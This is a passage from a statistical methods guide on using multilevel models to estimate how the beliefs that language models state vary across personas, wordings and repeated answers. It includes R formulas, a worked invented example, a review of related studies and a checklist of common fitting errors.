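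The interaction is easy to leave out, and its variance is then counted as repeat noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) has separate terms for brand, language, provider and prompt but no interactions, and rightly warns against reading its residual as pure repeat noise. In the invented study, the same omission would raise the apparent variance of repeats from 0.30 to about 0.49, so random sampling would seem to cause a third of the variation when it causes a fifth.

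With only one answer per combination, no analysis can separate the interaction from the repeat noise. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* could not separate its four-way interaction between complaint, persona, rewriting model and option order from the noise, and the two together made up 3.8% of the variance within complaints. This is less of a problem for token probabilities, which barely change between repeats, so the leftover variation with one reading per combination is nearly all interaction.

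### From averages to variances

When every combination has the same number of answers, a researcher can estimate the variances by subtraction alone. The researcher first calculates four quantities from the table of answers. The values below follow from the invented variances, and values from a real sample would differ from them by chance.

| Quantity | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of repeats within a combination | repeats | 0.300 |
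| Variance of combination averages, after removing wording and persona averages | interaction + repeats/5 | 0.260 |
| Variance of persona averages | persona + interaction/20 + repeats/100 | 0.913 |
| Variance of wording averages | wording + interaction/30 + repeats/150 | 0.109 |

The repeat variance is the variance within combinations, 0.30. Each combination's average covers five answers, so it contains a fifth of that variance, or 0.06, and the interaction variance is 0.26 − 0.06 = 0.20. A persona's average covers 20 wordings and 100 answers, so it contains 0.20/20 + 0.30/100 = 0.013 from these two sources, and the persona variance is 0.913 − 0.013 = 0.90. The same subtraction for wordings gives 0.10. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* estimates its components essentially this way. The method is awkward to use when a language model's refusals leave gaps in the table, which is one reason to use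 the more general software methods described below.

### The average belief and its standard error

The average of all 3,000 answers estimates μ. If the answers were independent, its standard error would be the square root of 1.50/3,000, or 0.022. This naive figure treats the study as if it had sampled 3,000 personas, when it sampled only 30. The correct calculation divides each variance by the number of separate draws from that source:

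standard error = √(0.10/20 + 0.90/30 + 0.20/600 + 0.30/3,000) = √0.0354 = 0.188

The correct standard error is more than eight times the naive one. Persona contributes 0.030 of the 0.0354 under the square root, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 personas.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 0.43 to 1.17 in log-odds, or from 61% to 76% as a probability. The naive interval would be only 68% to 70%.

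A simpler option is to average each cluster of related answers before the analysis. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends this when only the overall level matters, and notes that with clusters of equal size it is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model. In the invented study, a researcher could average each persona's 100 answers and treat the 30 averages as the data. The standard error would be √(0.913/30) = 0.174. This is slightly too small because all 30 personas answered the same 20 wordings, so an unusual set of wordings would shift every persona's average together. Lin therefore prefers a multilevel model when the design crosses conversations with items.

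The interval for μ describes the average persona, and individual personas vary much more. With a standard deviation of 0.95, 95% of personas lie between −1.06 and 2.66 in log-odds, or between 26% and 93%. A single answer from a new persona to a new wording varies even more, because all four sources of variation contribute. 95% of such answers would lie between 17% and 96%.

### Partial pooling for a single persona

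Suppose the researcher also wants to estimate one persona's own average. Partial pooling moves the persona's raw average towards μ by an amount that depends on the noise:

estimate = μ + weight × (persona's raw average − μ)

weight = persona variance / (persona variance + noise variance in the raw average)

If each persona had answered only once, and μ and the wording effects were known, the researcher could first subtract the wording's shift from each answer. The noise variance of an answer would then be the interaction variance plus the repeat variance, 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the answer's weight would be 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64. A persona whose answer was 1.4 above the average would get an estimate 0.9 above it. In probabilities, the raw answer would be 90% and the estimate 85%.

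The adjustment is right on average because an unusually high answer is more likely than not to have been raised by chance. If the researcher took everyone who scored 1.4 above the average and asked them again with new wordings, their answers would tend to be closer to 0.9 above it. The estimate still has a standard deviation of the square root of 0.90 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.57, which gives a 95% interval from about 64% to 94%.

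With all 100 answers, the noise falls to 0.013 and the weight rises to 0.99, so pooling hardly changes anything. A hundred repeats of one wording would give a weight of only 0.82, because they would remove the repeat noise but leave the interaction of 0.20. Pooling is most useful in studies with many personas and few answers from each, especially when the goal is to identify the most extreme personas, because their raw averages are the most likely to have been exaggerated by chance.

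### The typical persona and the average over contexts

Converting μ = 0.8 back to a probability gives 69%, which is the median persona's probability with a typical wording. The average of all the stated probabilities is lower, at about 66%.

The difference arises because log-odds convert to probabilities along a curve. An answer 1.2 above the average in log-odds has a probability of 88%, which is 19 points above 69%, while an answer 1.2 below has a probability of 40%, which is 29 points below. Downward shifts lower the probability more than equal upward shifts raise it, so the average probability falls towards 50%. A common approximation divides μ by √(1 + 0.346 × variance) before converting. With a total variance of 1.5, this gives 0.8/1.23 = 0.65 in log-odds, or 66%.

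Statisticians call the 69% figure conditional and the 66% figure marginal, or population-averaged. Scherrer and colleagues' marginal action likelihood is also a population average. The average over contexts is suited to estimating what users will receive overall, while the typical value describes a persona near the middle of the range. The two differ by only 3 points here, but with the same μ and a total variance of 6, the average would be about 61%.

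### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every persona answers every wording, so wording 7 is the same text for all of them. A design is nested when each unit belongs to only one larger unit. If a researcher writes five descriptions of the union organiser and five of the economist, the descriptions are nested within personas, because the organiser's third description is a different text from the economist's third. Conversations are also nested within personas if each conversation has only one persona.

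With nesting, there is no separate description × persona interaction to estimate, because nobody can observe the organiser's description with the economist. The equation for this case is

y = μ + persona + description within persona + repeat noise

Numbering nested descriptions often leads to mistakes. If the table labels each persona's descriptions 1 to 5 and the researcher enters "description" as an ordinary grouping variable, the software will estimate a single shift for all descriptions numbered 3, even though they belong to different personas. The researcher can prevent this by giving every description a unique label or specifying the nesting in the model. One study can contain both nested and crossed groupings, such as descriptions nested in personas but crossed with wordings.

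### Formulas for the software

Researchers often fit these statistical models with lme4, a free package for the programming language R. For the invented study, the command is:

```
lmer(logodds ~ 1 + (1 | wording) + (1 | persona) + (1 | wording:persona),
     data = answers)
```

The first 1 stands for μ. In each bracket, the grouping variable goes to the right of the bar and whatever varies between groups goes to the left (*Symbolic Formulae for Linear Mixed Models*, 2019). So `(1 | persona)` gives each persona its own shift, and `wording:persona` treats each combination of wording and persona as a group. The formula has no term for repeat noise because the software always adds a residual. For descriptions nested in personas, the researcher would write `(1 | persona/description)`, which is short for `(1 | persona) + (1 | persona:description)`.

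The software turns the formula into a matrix equation, y = Xβ + Zb + e. In the invented study, y is the list of 3,000 log-odds, X is a single column of 3,000 ones, and β is μ. The list b holds 650 unknown shifts, of which 20 are for wordings, 30 for personas and 600 for combinations. Z has one column for each shift and one row for each answer. Each row has ones in the three columns for that answer's wording, persona and combination, and zeros in the other 647. The repeat noise is e. Any fixed effects, such as the order of answer options, would add columns to X.

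### Restricted maximum likelihood

By default, lme4 uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the values of μ and the variances that make the observed answers most probable. Its variance estimates tend to be too small because it measures spread around the sample average, which is at least as close to the data as the true average is. REML corrects for this. If three personas have exact averages of 0, 1 and 2, the squared deviations add up to 2. Maximum likelihood divides this by 3 and gets 0.67, while REML divides by 2 and gets 1. With 30 personas, the correction is about 3%.

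*Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the search works. The software starts with a trial value for the ratio of each kind of shift's standard deviation to that of the repeat noise. (The correct ratios in the invented study are 0.58 for wording, 1.73 for persona and 0.82 for the interaction.) Given those trial ratios, it solves a set of linear equations for the best μ and all 650 shifts, with a penalty on large shifts that produces the partial pooling. It then scores the result, adjusts the ratios and tries again until the score stops improving. The search may end with a ratio of exactly zero, which can be a sign of too little data rather than no variation.

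### Bayesian fitting and priors

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what values of each unknown are plausible before anyone sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. The R package brms, which Bürkner (2017), in *Advanced Bayesian Multilevel Modeling with the R Package brms*, introduces, uses nearly the same formula as lme4:

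```
brm(logodds ~ 1 + (1 | wording) + (1 | persona) + (1 | wording:persona),
    data = answers,
    prior = c(prior(normal(0, 1.5), class = "Intercept"),
              prior(normal(0, 1), class = "sd"),
              prior(normal(0, 1), class = "sigma")))
```

This command runs a program called Stan, which draws thousands of samples from the posterior. Each sample is a complete set of values for μ, the standard deviations and the 650 shifts. To get an interval for the average probability over contexts, the researcher calculates that average in every sample and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This interval accounts for uncertainty about the variances, which the simple calculation of 1.96 standard errors leaves out.

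The line with `class = "sd"` sets the prior for the standard deviations of the wording, persona and interaction shifts. Because a standard deviation can't be negative, the software uses only the right half of the bell curve, called a half-normal distribution. With a scale of 1, this distribution puts 95% of the prior probability below 1.96. In this example, a persona standard deviation of 2 would spread 95% of personas from 4% to 99%, so the prior allows almost any realistic spread while giving unrealistic ones low probability.

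With 30 personas, this prior lowers the estimated persona standard deviation only from about 0.95 to 0.93. The prior matters more when there are few groups. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on automated scoring of short answers, refits its most complex mixed model with Bayesian methods because it compares few studies and training methods, and to avoid overconfident estimates at the zero boundary. With only four personas, the estimate will still look sensible, but much of it may come from the prior. A researcher should refit with a different prior scale and see whether the result changes.

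For a large balanced study like the invented one, REML and a Bayesian analysis give almost the same estimates, and REML is much faster. The Bayesian analysis is more attractive when there are few groups, when the answer format is unusual, or when the researcher wants derived quantities such as the average probability.

### Yes/no answers and ratings

A yes or no has no log-odds of its own. A generalized linear mixed model handles such answers by applying the sum to the probability *p* of a yes:

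log-odds of p = μ + wording + persona + wording × persona

Each answer is then like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on yes with probability *p*. If a combination's log-odds are 0.6, *p* is 65%, and five repeats would contain about three yeses on average. The equation has no repeat noise because the coin toss already supplies the chance variation. With a column `yes` that contains ones and zeros, the lme4 command becomes:

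```
glmer(yes ~ 1 + (1 | wording) + (1 | persona) + (1 | wording:persona),
      data = answers, family = binomial)
```

In brms, the same formula goes with `family = bernoulli()`.

Shares of variance from this version are not comparable with those from stated probabilities. To calculate a share for yes/no answers, analysts usually assign the coin toss a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. If the invented study's other variances stayed the same, the persona share would fall from 60% to 0.90/4.49, or 20%, even though the personas would differ as much as before.

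The estimate also measures the language model's tendency to say yes, which may differ from its belief. If a capable language model's choices flip at a threshold, as Smolin and Wilder found, most combinations of prompt and persona will produce five yeses or none. The estimated persona variance can then be very large even though the underlying beliefs differ only slightly. Using stated probabilities avoids this problem when the language model will give them.

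Ratings such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" call for an ordinal version. It imagines a continuous scale of agreement, divided by cut points into the available answers. For a five-point rating there are four cut points, and for each one

log-odds that the rating is k or lower = cut point k − (wording + persona + wording × persona)

The cut points replace μ, since raising every cut point by 1 has the same effect as lowering μ by 1. Suppose the cut points are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A combination with no shifts gives the five ratings with probabilities of 12%, 26%, 24%, 26% and 12%. If the shifts add up to 0.8, the probabilities become 6%, 16%, 21%, 34% and 23%.

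The cut points don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from "neutral" to "agree" can differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Treating the ratings as the numbers 1 to 5 would assume these steps are equal. In brms, the only change needed is `family = cumulative("logit")`. The lme4 package doesn't fit ordinal models, but the R package ordinal does.

### More questions

A study of many claims, or items, needs more terms. If each item has its own set of wordings, the wordings nest within items, and a suitable equation is

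y = μ + item + wording within item + persona + persona × item + persona × wording + repeat noise

The persona term now describes a persona's tendency to give high or low answers to every item, and the persona × item term describes its particular view of one claim. The persona × item term is more interesting in most belief studies, because a persona that agrees with every statement will have a large persona term without holding any distinctive opinions.

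*Machine individuality* (2026) makes the same separation across language models. The study collected repeated ratings of words on 14 scales. For each scale, it fitted a shift for every word, a shift for every language model and an interaction between the two. It interprets the word shifts as consensus, the language-model shifts as bias and the interaction as idiosyncrasy. Comparing the models' average ratings would have shown only the bias.

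When the equation includes items, μ is the average over all claims, which means little if the claims are unrelated. The researcher would normally report, for each claim, μ plus the item's shift, or give each item a fixed effect.

### Random slopes

So far each persona has differed from the others only in its level. A persona may also respond differently to a change in the context. Suppose the researcher runs the whole invented study a second time, placing the same essay on labour markets before every question. With *x* equal to 1 after the essay and 0 otherwise, the extra terms are

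(average effect + persona's own deviation from it) × x

Each persona's deviation from the essay's average effect is a random slope. In lme4 and brms, the formula gains a fixed term `essay`, and `(1 | persona)` becomes `(1 + essay | persona)`. If the essay lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between personas, it would raise them for about one persona in ten. Reporting only the average would hide this.

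Leaving out the random slope also makes the average effect look too precise. Without it, the standard error is about 0.015, based on 6,000 answers. The correct standard error is 0.074, about five times as large, because the study observed only 30 personas' reactions to the essay. Lin advises adding a random slope when the condition varies within sessions or items, unless the software cannot fit it. Even the correct standard error applies only to this essay, because the researcher used no other.

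Bates and colleagues illustrate random slopes with 18 people on a restricted sleep schedule. Reaction times lengthened by an average of 10.5 milliseconds per day, with a standard deviation of 5.9 between people, so some hardly slowed down and others slowed by 20 milliseconds a day. By default, lme4 also estimates the correlation between people's initial reaction times and how quickly they slowed down. Researchers sometimes remove this correlation to simplify the fit, by writing two bars (`||`) instead of one in the model formula. Bates and colleagues warn that the results then depend on where the predictor's zero is set. Removing the correlation is therefore reasonable when the predictor is the number of earlier messages in a conversation, where zero has a natural meaning, but not when it is a political scale with an arbitrary starting point.

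### The default assistant and several language models

To include the default assistant, the researcher adds it to the table with its own fixed effect. The persona shift should then apply only to the 30 sampled personas. If a column `default` is 1 for the default assistant and `assigned` is 1 for everyone else, the formula is:

```
logodds ~ 1 + default + (0 + assigned | persona) + (1 | wording) +
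          (1 | wording:persona)
```

The 0 removes the usual persona shift, so the software no longer treats the default assistant as one more draw from the persona library. With the same 20 wordings and five repeats, the standard error of the default assistant's average would be √(0.10/20 + 0.20/20 + 0.30/100) = 0.13. This is smaller than the 0.188 for μ because it includes no uncertainty from sampling personas.

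When a study compares three named language models, each should normally have a fixed effect. Replacing `(1 | persona)` with `(0 + llm | persona)`, where `llm` is the language model's name, lets the persona variance differ between them. One language model might barely change its answer when playing the union organiser, while another changes its answer a lot. The fit also estimates the correlation between each pair of language models' persona effects, which indicates whether the same personas raise both language models' answers.

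Treating language models as random effects makes sense only if the researcher wants to generalise to a larger population of them. Lin suggests using at least 20 language models to get a stable estimate of the variance between them, and regards results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. It is also unclear what population such a sample would represent, since many language models come from a few companies and share training methods.

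### HiBayES

Most work on hierarchical models for AI evaluation concerns ability, but its methods can also be used to study beliefs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The framework combines generalized linear models for different kinds of data, several levels of grouping, Bayesian fitting, and WAIC, a score for comparing how well statistical models are estimated to predict new data. Its software reads logs from Inspect, the Institute's program for running tests, and lets users add their own statistical models.

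Luettgau and colleagues first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two areas. They present this as a correction of an overestimate, but it is partly a change of estimand, from accuracy on the average question to accuracy in the average area. Researchers studying beliefs face the same choice when they have more answers from some personas than from others.

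The next example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding tests and two reasoning tests. T-tests and HiBayES both found that GPT-4o did better on one test of each kind. On that coding test, HiBayES gave ranges of 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On the reasoning test, the ranges were 75–78% and 80–83%, so the coding gap was clearly larger. The t-tests showed only that both gaps were statistically significant, although ordinary confidence intervals could also have shown their sizes.

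The equation for this comparison nests the tests within each language model, even though both language models took the same tests, so it has no term for a test being hard for both. A belief study would make the same omission if it estimated a separate wording shift for each persona but no shift shared by all personas. The crossed equation is better for such a study because it uses the answers of all 30 personas to estimate the effect of each wording.

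The last example does include shared task effects. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, up to ten times per task, and varied how much reasoning two of them did. The language models often solved a task every time or never. A beta-binomial model, which allows for this extra clustering, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model, which treats attempts like independent coin tosses. It also beat a version without reasoning effort or extra clustering. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more reasoning improved performance for some of the language models. The beta-binomial could also suit yes/no belief data, in which a combination often produces all yeses or all noes.

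Several of the examples in HiBayES use a prior that needs care before anyone copies it for belief data. It is a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 on the standard deviation between groups, which assumes that groups differ very little. Coding and reasoning differed by 1.8 in log-odds, far more than this prior makes likely, but the estimates for the two areas stayed close to the raw averages because there were thousands of answers. In the invented study, the same prior would pull the estimated persona standard deviation from 0.95 down to about 0.6, making the belief look considerably more stable than it is.

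Luettgau and colleagues compare two estimates by checking how much their intervals overlap. They treat no overlap as evidence of a difference, partial overlap as inconclusive, and complete overlap as evidence of equivalence. But two very wide intervals can overlap completely because there is little data, and partial overlap can occur even when the difference is clear. If two independent estimates are 0.30 apart and each has a standard error of 0.10, their 95% intervals overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.58, which excludes zero. A better method is to subtract one estimate from the other in every posterior sample and examine the resulting differences.

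*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two forms of resampling. On the agent tasks, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability helps when answers are hard to collect, but a strong prior can also make an estimate stable by holding it near the wrong value.

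## Errors in the fitted model and how to detect them

Software for mixed-effects models returns a table of variances for almost any data, including data that can't support one. Some errors trigger a warning or show up in a plot or a second fit, but others can be detected only if the researcher collected the answers needed to reveal them.

### Too few personas or wordings

The number of personas limits how precisely the model can estimate the variance between them, however many answers each persona gives. Suppose the averages of four personas have a standard deviation of 0.95 in log-odds, and each average includes enough answers to make its noise negligible. If persona averages are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.54 to 3.5. With 30 personas and the same observed standard deviation, it runs from 0.76 to 1.28.

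The estimated persona variance can also be exactly zero. Suppose the true persona variance is 0.10 and noise adds another 0.10 to the variance of the persona averages. In 39% of studies with three personas, the averages will vary less than expected from noise alone. Subtracting the noise variance then gives a negative estimate, which the software reports as zero. With 30 personas, this happens about 1% of the time.

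The lme4 package prints a message when a fit is singular. According to the help page for its *isSingular* function, the usual signs are a variance close to zero or a correlation between random effects of almost exactly 1 or −1. When each group has three or more random effects, a fit can be singular even though no single number in the table of estimates looks odd, so running *isSingular* is safer than inspecting the table.

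*Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains, with 5,000 data sets for each number of mountains. Many of the variance estimates were zero, which makes a fit singular, especially with few mountains. Discarding the singular fits made the bias worse, because the remaining estimates were too high on average. A researcher who redraws the personas until the singular-fit warning disappears is also discarding singular fits, and so introduces the same bias.

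Oberpriller and colleagues advise starting with a mixed-effects model and switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular. That works for estimating an average effect, but it is less useful in a belief study, where the spread across a population of personas is often the main result. The lme4 help page lists other remedies, including simpler designs, dropping terms, and priors that keep variances away from zero, but says statisticians have not agreed on one. A Bayesian fit seems the best choice for belief data, since it gives a range of plausible standard deviations instead of a single estimate of zero.

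*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends giving standard deviations a half-Cauchy prior, which resembles the half-normal but has a much longer tail. It argues against the inverse-gamma prior, once a common default, because that prior rules out a variance of zero and can distort the results when most true effects are small.

*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) shows how far a prior can move a result. Nakajima had GPT-4.1 adopt 16 personas and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each persona played six episodes of each of four versions of the game. An episode scored 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many players cooperated in the first round. Nakajima estimated how much of the variation in these scores lay between personas, using priors that add a few imaginary episodes to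 each persona's six real ones.

| Imaginary episodes added per possible score | Share of variation between personas, across the four versions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47–54% |
| 0.5 | 63–71% |
| 0.25 | 75–83% |
| None | 85–96% |

Every row uses the same data. For a persona that cooperated fully in all six episodes, the estimated cooperation rate is 100% with no prior, 94% with the weakest prior and 83% with the strongest. A stronger prior pulls the estimates for extreme personas towards the middle and makes each persona look less consistent. Six episodes are too few to show which estimate is right, because a persona that cooperates 90% of the time would still cooperate in all six in about half of all studies. Nakajima reasonably concludes that personas account for a substantial share of the variation, but not that they account for most of it.

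Having only 16 personas adds a separate source of uncertainty. In one version of the game, resampling only the episodes gave an interval of 0.41–0.44 for the standard deviation between personas. Resampling the personas as well widened it to 0.27–0.49.

A prior that looks weak in each group can also have a large effect on the overall estimate. In a further analysis, Nakajima measured how often choices followed the task's text when it conflicted with the persona. The raw figure was 12.8%. A prior of one imaginary episode per score raised it to 20.5%, because it added three episodes to each of 40 groups, for a total of 120 imaginary episodes alongside 352 real ones. If refitting with a narrower and a wider prior gives different results, the researcher should publish all of them.

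### Two camps behind one average

If half the personas have log-odds of +2 (a probability of 88%) and half have −2 (12%), their average is zero, or 50%, the same as if every persona were undecided. The variance across personas differs between these two cases, but two opposed groups can have the same variance as a single wide spread.

Nakajima's personas are a real example. Half had mostly cooperative traits, such as patience, and half had mostly competitive ones. Across the four versions, the cooperative group cooperated in 62–87% of first rounds and the competitive group in 8–18%. The overall averages, 35–51%, fell inside or just below a range Nakajima had set in advance from human data, although few personas behaved like the average. However, the choices were all-or-nothing, which can split personas with slightly different beliefs into separate groups.

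A plot of the persona averages will usually show the camps, and a posterior predictive check makes the comparison more formal:

1. Draw a set of values for μ and the variances from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a new study with the same number of personas, wordings and repeats.
3. Calculate a feature of the simulated study that a bell curve might get wrong, such as the number of personas between 27% and 73%.
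4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see where the real study's value falls.

Suppose 30 personas form two equal camps at +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each camp. The fitted bell curve has a standard deviation of about 2.06, so a typical simulation has 11 personas between 27% and 73%, while the real data would usually have one or none. Step 2 needs to simulate new personas because reusing the estimated shifts of the real ones would reproduce the two camps and hide the problem. The mean and variance are poor features to check because the fit has already matched them.

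If the plot shows two groups, the researcher should first look for a known trait that separates them. Nakajima's cooperative label was based on the traits in each description, before any games were played, so it could enter the statistical model as a fixed effect. The random effect would then describe the differences within each group.

When no known trait explains the camps, a mixture model can replace the single bell curve with two:

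persona shift = a draw from camp A with probability *q*, or from camp B with probability 1 − *q*

The fit estimates *q*, each camp's mean and standard deviation, and the probability that each persona belongs to each camp. In the example above, a persona with log-odds of 0.25 would have a 98% probability of belonging to the upper camp. The report would then give two beliefs and the size of each camp, which is more informative than a single figure of 50%.

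Fitting a mixture requires more personas than fitting a single distribution, and estimates for small groups of personas are especially sensitive to the prior. In simulations of a related mixture, *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models* (2017) found that a very wide half-Cauchy prior greatly inflated the standard deviations in the smaller class. A mixture can also fit two groups to a single skewed distribution, so a better fit alone does not prove that the groups exist.

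### A low ICC when nearly every answer agrees

The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low because repeats vary a lot or because personas hardly differ. For example, in *Answering the persona, not the person*, GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The table shows three of the questions, with each variance given as a fraction of the variance in real people's answers.

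| Question | ICC | Pairs of repeats that match exactly | Variance between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.645 | 92.1% | 0.045 |
| Loyalty to leaders | 0.781 | 73.6% | 0.263 |
| Personal responsibility for the climate | 0.947 | 62.2% | 0.038 |

Interest in politics was the least reliable of the 15 questions by ICC but the most reliable by exact agreement. GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of personas in the main survey, so there was little variation, and about a third of that variation came from the few personas whose answers changed between repeats. Loyalty to leaders had a higher ICC even though its answers varied almost six times as much between repeats.

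Exact agreement tends to fall as a scale gets more options. The remedy is to report the ICC alongside both standard deviations and the share of answers in the most common category. If every answer is identical, the ICC is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, even though the answer is very stable.

### Persona effects that come from the writer

In many studies a language model writes the persona descriptions, or rewrites the question in each persona's voice. Differences that look like persona effects may then come from the writer. The complaint study *Same Facts, Different Remedy* shows how large these differences can be, because its two rewriters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in all 36 voices. The shares of variation within a complaint, for the probability of a payment given by the deciding system, Jev, were:

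| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appeared with both rewriters | 1.6% |
| Systematic differences between the rewriters | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriter | 39% |
| Option order and chance | 12% |

If a single rewriter had written every version of every complaint, the 47% would have disappeared and the 39% would have been indistinguishable from a persona effect. On these figures, such a study could have attributed about three-quarters of the remaining variation to personas.

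For pairs of texts, the study also measured how much probability would have to move between remedies to turn one answer into the other. This distance was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, 0.091 for two rewriters' versions of the same persona, and 0.092 for two rewriters' versions of different personas. Changing the persona therefore added almost nothing to the effect of a new paraphrase.

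A researcher can guard against this error by having at least two writers each produce texts for every persona, preferably several. Terms for writer and for writer × persona then separate the writers' effects from the personas'. But two writers are too few to estimate how much writers vary in general. The 95% interval of 42–52% for rewriter differences comes from resampling complaints while keeping the same two rewriters, so it doesn't account for how a third rewriter might differ.

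Rewriting can change the content too. Two other language models audited the rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites it checked, and the other did so in 11.7%. They rarely flagged the same rewrites, so human readers should check at least a sample.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Language models sometimes refuse to answer or reply with an essay that contains no rating. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of prompts with a biography and 48% of survey items. Most of the failures were general overviews of the issue, and allowing longer replies didn't help. Ratings were missing more often for conservative personas than for liberal ones, so the usable ratings overrepresented liberal personas.

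The rate of missing or invalid answers also depends on the topic and the answer format. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) dropped from its main analysis any question that at least one language model refused every time. These included the two questions that human respondents had most often declined to answer, which asked about their left–right position and about sexual harassment claims. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that more than 10% of answers to questions with numeric options were invalid, and that rates of invalid answers differed between demographic groups. A strict format and automatic retries can sometimes prevent these losses. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used both and lost almost no answers to refusals or formatting errors. It lost more when services were unavailable.

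If half the personas would say 70% and half 30%, but the second group refuses half the time, the plain average of the answers is 57%, not 50%. A mixed-effects model can largely correct this because it estimates an average for each persona, which keeps those that answer more often from dominating the overall estimate. It can't correct for refusals that depend on the answer itself. If a persona refuses only when it would have given an extreme number, its remaining answers will be too moderate, and the bias can't be detected from those answers.

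The first check is to tabulate missing answers by persona, wording and condition, ideally with the reason each is missing. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) distinguishes refusing the task from refusing to adopt the persona, and only refusing the task has much to do with the question. A separate mixed-effects model, with refusal (yes/no) as the outcome, can then show which contexts produce refusals.

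The next step is to check whether the missing answers could change the conclusion. *GYROval* (2026) excludes refusals, then repeats the analysis with each question's most common answer in their place. This is easy, but it tends to reduce the variance, so it is a weak test for a study of how much answers vary.

Filling in unreadable replies with extreme values shows how much they could change an estimate. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a run of yes or no verdicts earlier in a conversation shifts a language model's next verdict. Across 12 models the shift was 0.17 standard deviations, with about 7% of replies unreadable. The estimate fell to 0.03 when these were filled in with the answers that would most weaken the effect, and rose to 0.32 with those that would most strengthen it. The direction stayed the same, but the size was much less certain than the original interval of 0.13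 to 0.21 suggested. Temkit also found that an earlier version of the software for reading replies had recognised "no" more readily than "yes", which made the effect look smaller. Reading a sample of replies by hand would catch this error.

### Answers at the ends of the scale

A belief at 99% has almost no room to rise, so an essay that strengthens it will seem to have no effect, and the language model can look insensitive to context. In Nakajima's study, GPT-4.1 without a persona looked completely stable because it never cooperated in the first round at any tested probability of the game continuing. But rewording and moving one sentence raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40.

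Many answers at 0% or 100%, or at either end of a rating scale, are a sign of floor or ceiling effects. Less one-sided claims leave room for answers to move in both directions. For data already collected, the statistical model can treat an answer of 99% as censored, meaning "99% or more". Token probabilities may also show differences that rounded answers hide.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model gives nearly identical answers when a question is repeated, so the repeat variance comes out close to zero and the ICC close to one. *Answering the persona, not the person* therefore left Gemini, which had answered at temperature zero, out of its repeat test. Five identical answers contain no more information than one. Temperature zero can also exaggerate differences on yes/no questions, because a persona with a 51% probability of "yes" and another with 49% will give opposite answers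 every time.

Stability at temperature zero is also weak evidence of stability across wordings. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five open language models multiple-choice questions under 41 personas and 48 combinations of persona format, question format and temperature. Answers were generally steadiest at temperature zero, but question format caused more instability than temperature did. To measure repeat variance, researchers should sample at the temperature people use in practice.

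### Omitted terms and unrepeated combinations

A fitted model that gives each persona only one shift assumes that personas keep the same order under every wording. But Guerra-Solano and Li found that, for every language model, the most and least accurate personas changed between a stable combination of settings and an unstable one. To detect this error, a researcher can plot one line per persona across wordings or conditions and check whether the lines cross or fan out. The remedy is to add an interaction, or a random slope if the researcher is estimating the effect of a condition.

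Leaving out group differences altogether can produce far too many false positives. Oberpriller and colleagues simulated a temperature effect that varied between mountains but averaged zero. A regression that ignored the mountains gave a significant effect in about 20% of data sets, when the correct rate was 5%. With more variation between mountains, the rate rose to about 80%.

Separating an interaction from repeat noise requires repeating some combinations, but not all of them. In the invented study, one answer for each of the 600 combinations would give a leftover variance of 0.50, which includes both the interaction and the noise. Repeating the question in 100 randomly chosen combinations would give a noise estimate of 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04, leaving 0.20 for the interaction.

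### The checks in order

Problems with the design come first, because no later analysis can repair them.

1. Check that each persona has texts from more than one writer, and that at least some combinations have repeats.
2. Check the temperature. If it was zero, do not interpret the repeat variance.
3. Tabulate refusals and unreadable answers by persona, wording and condition, and read a sample of the replies.
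4. Plot the answers and look for piles at the ends of the scale.
5. Plot the persona averages to look for camps, and one line per persona across wordings to look for interactions.
6. Fit the statistical model with the interactions and random slopes that the design supports, and test for a singular fit.
7. Refit with a narrower and a wider prior.
8. Simulate new personas from the fit and compare them with the real ones.
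9. Read each ICC next to the standard deviations, the rate of exact agreement and the share of the most common answer.
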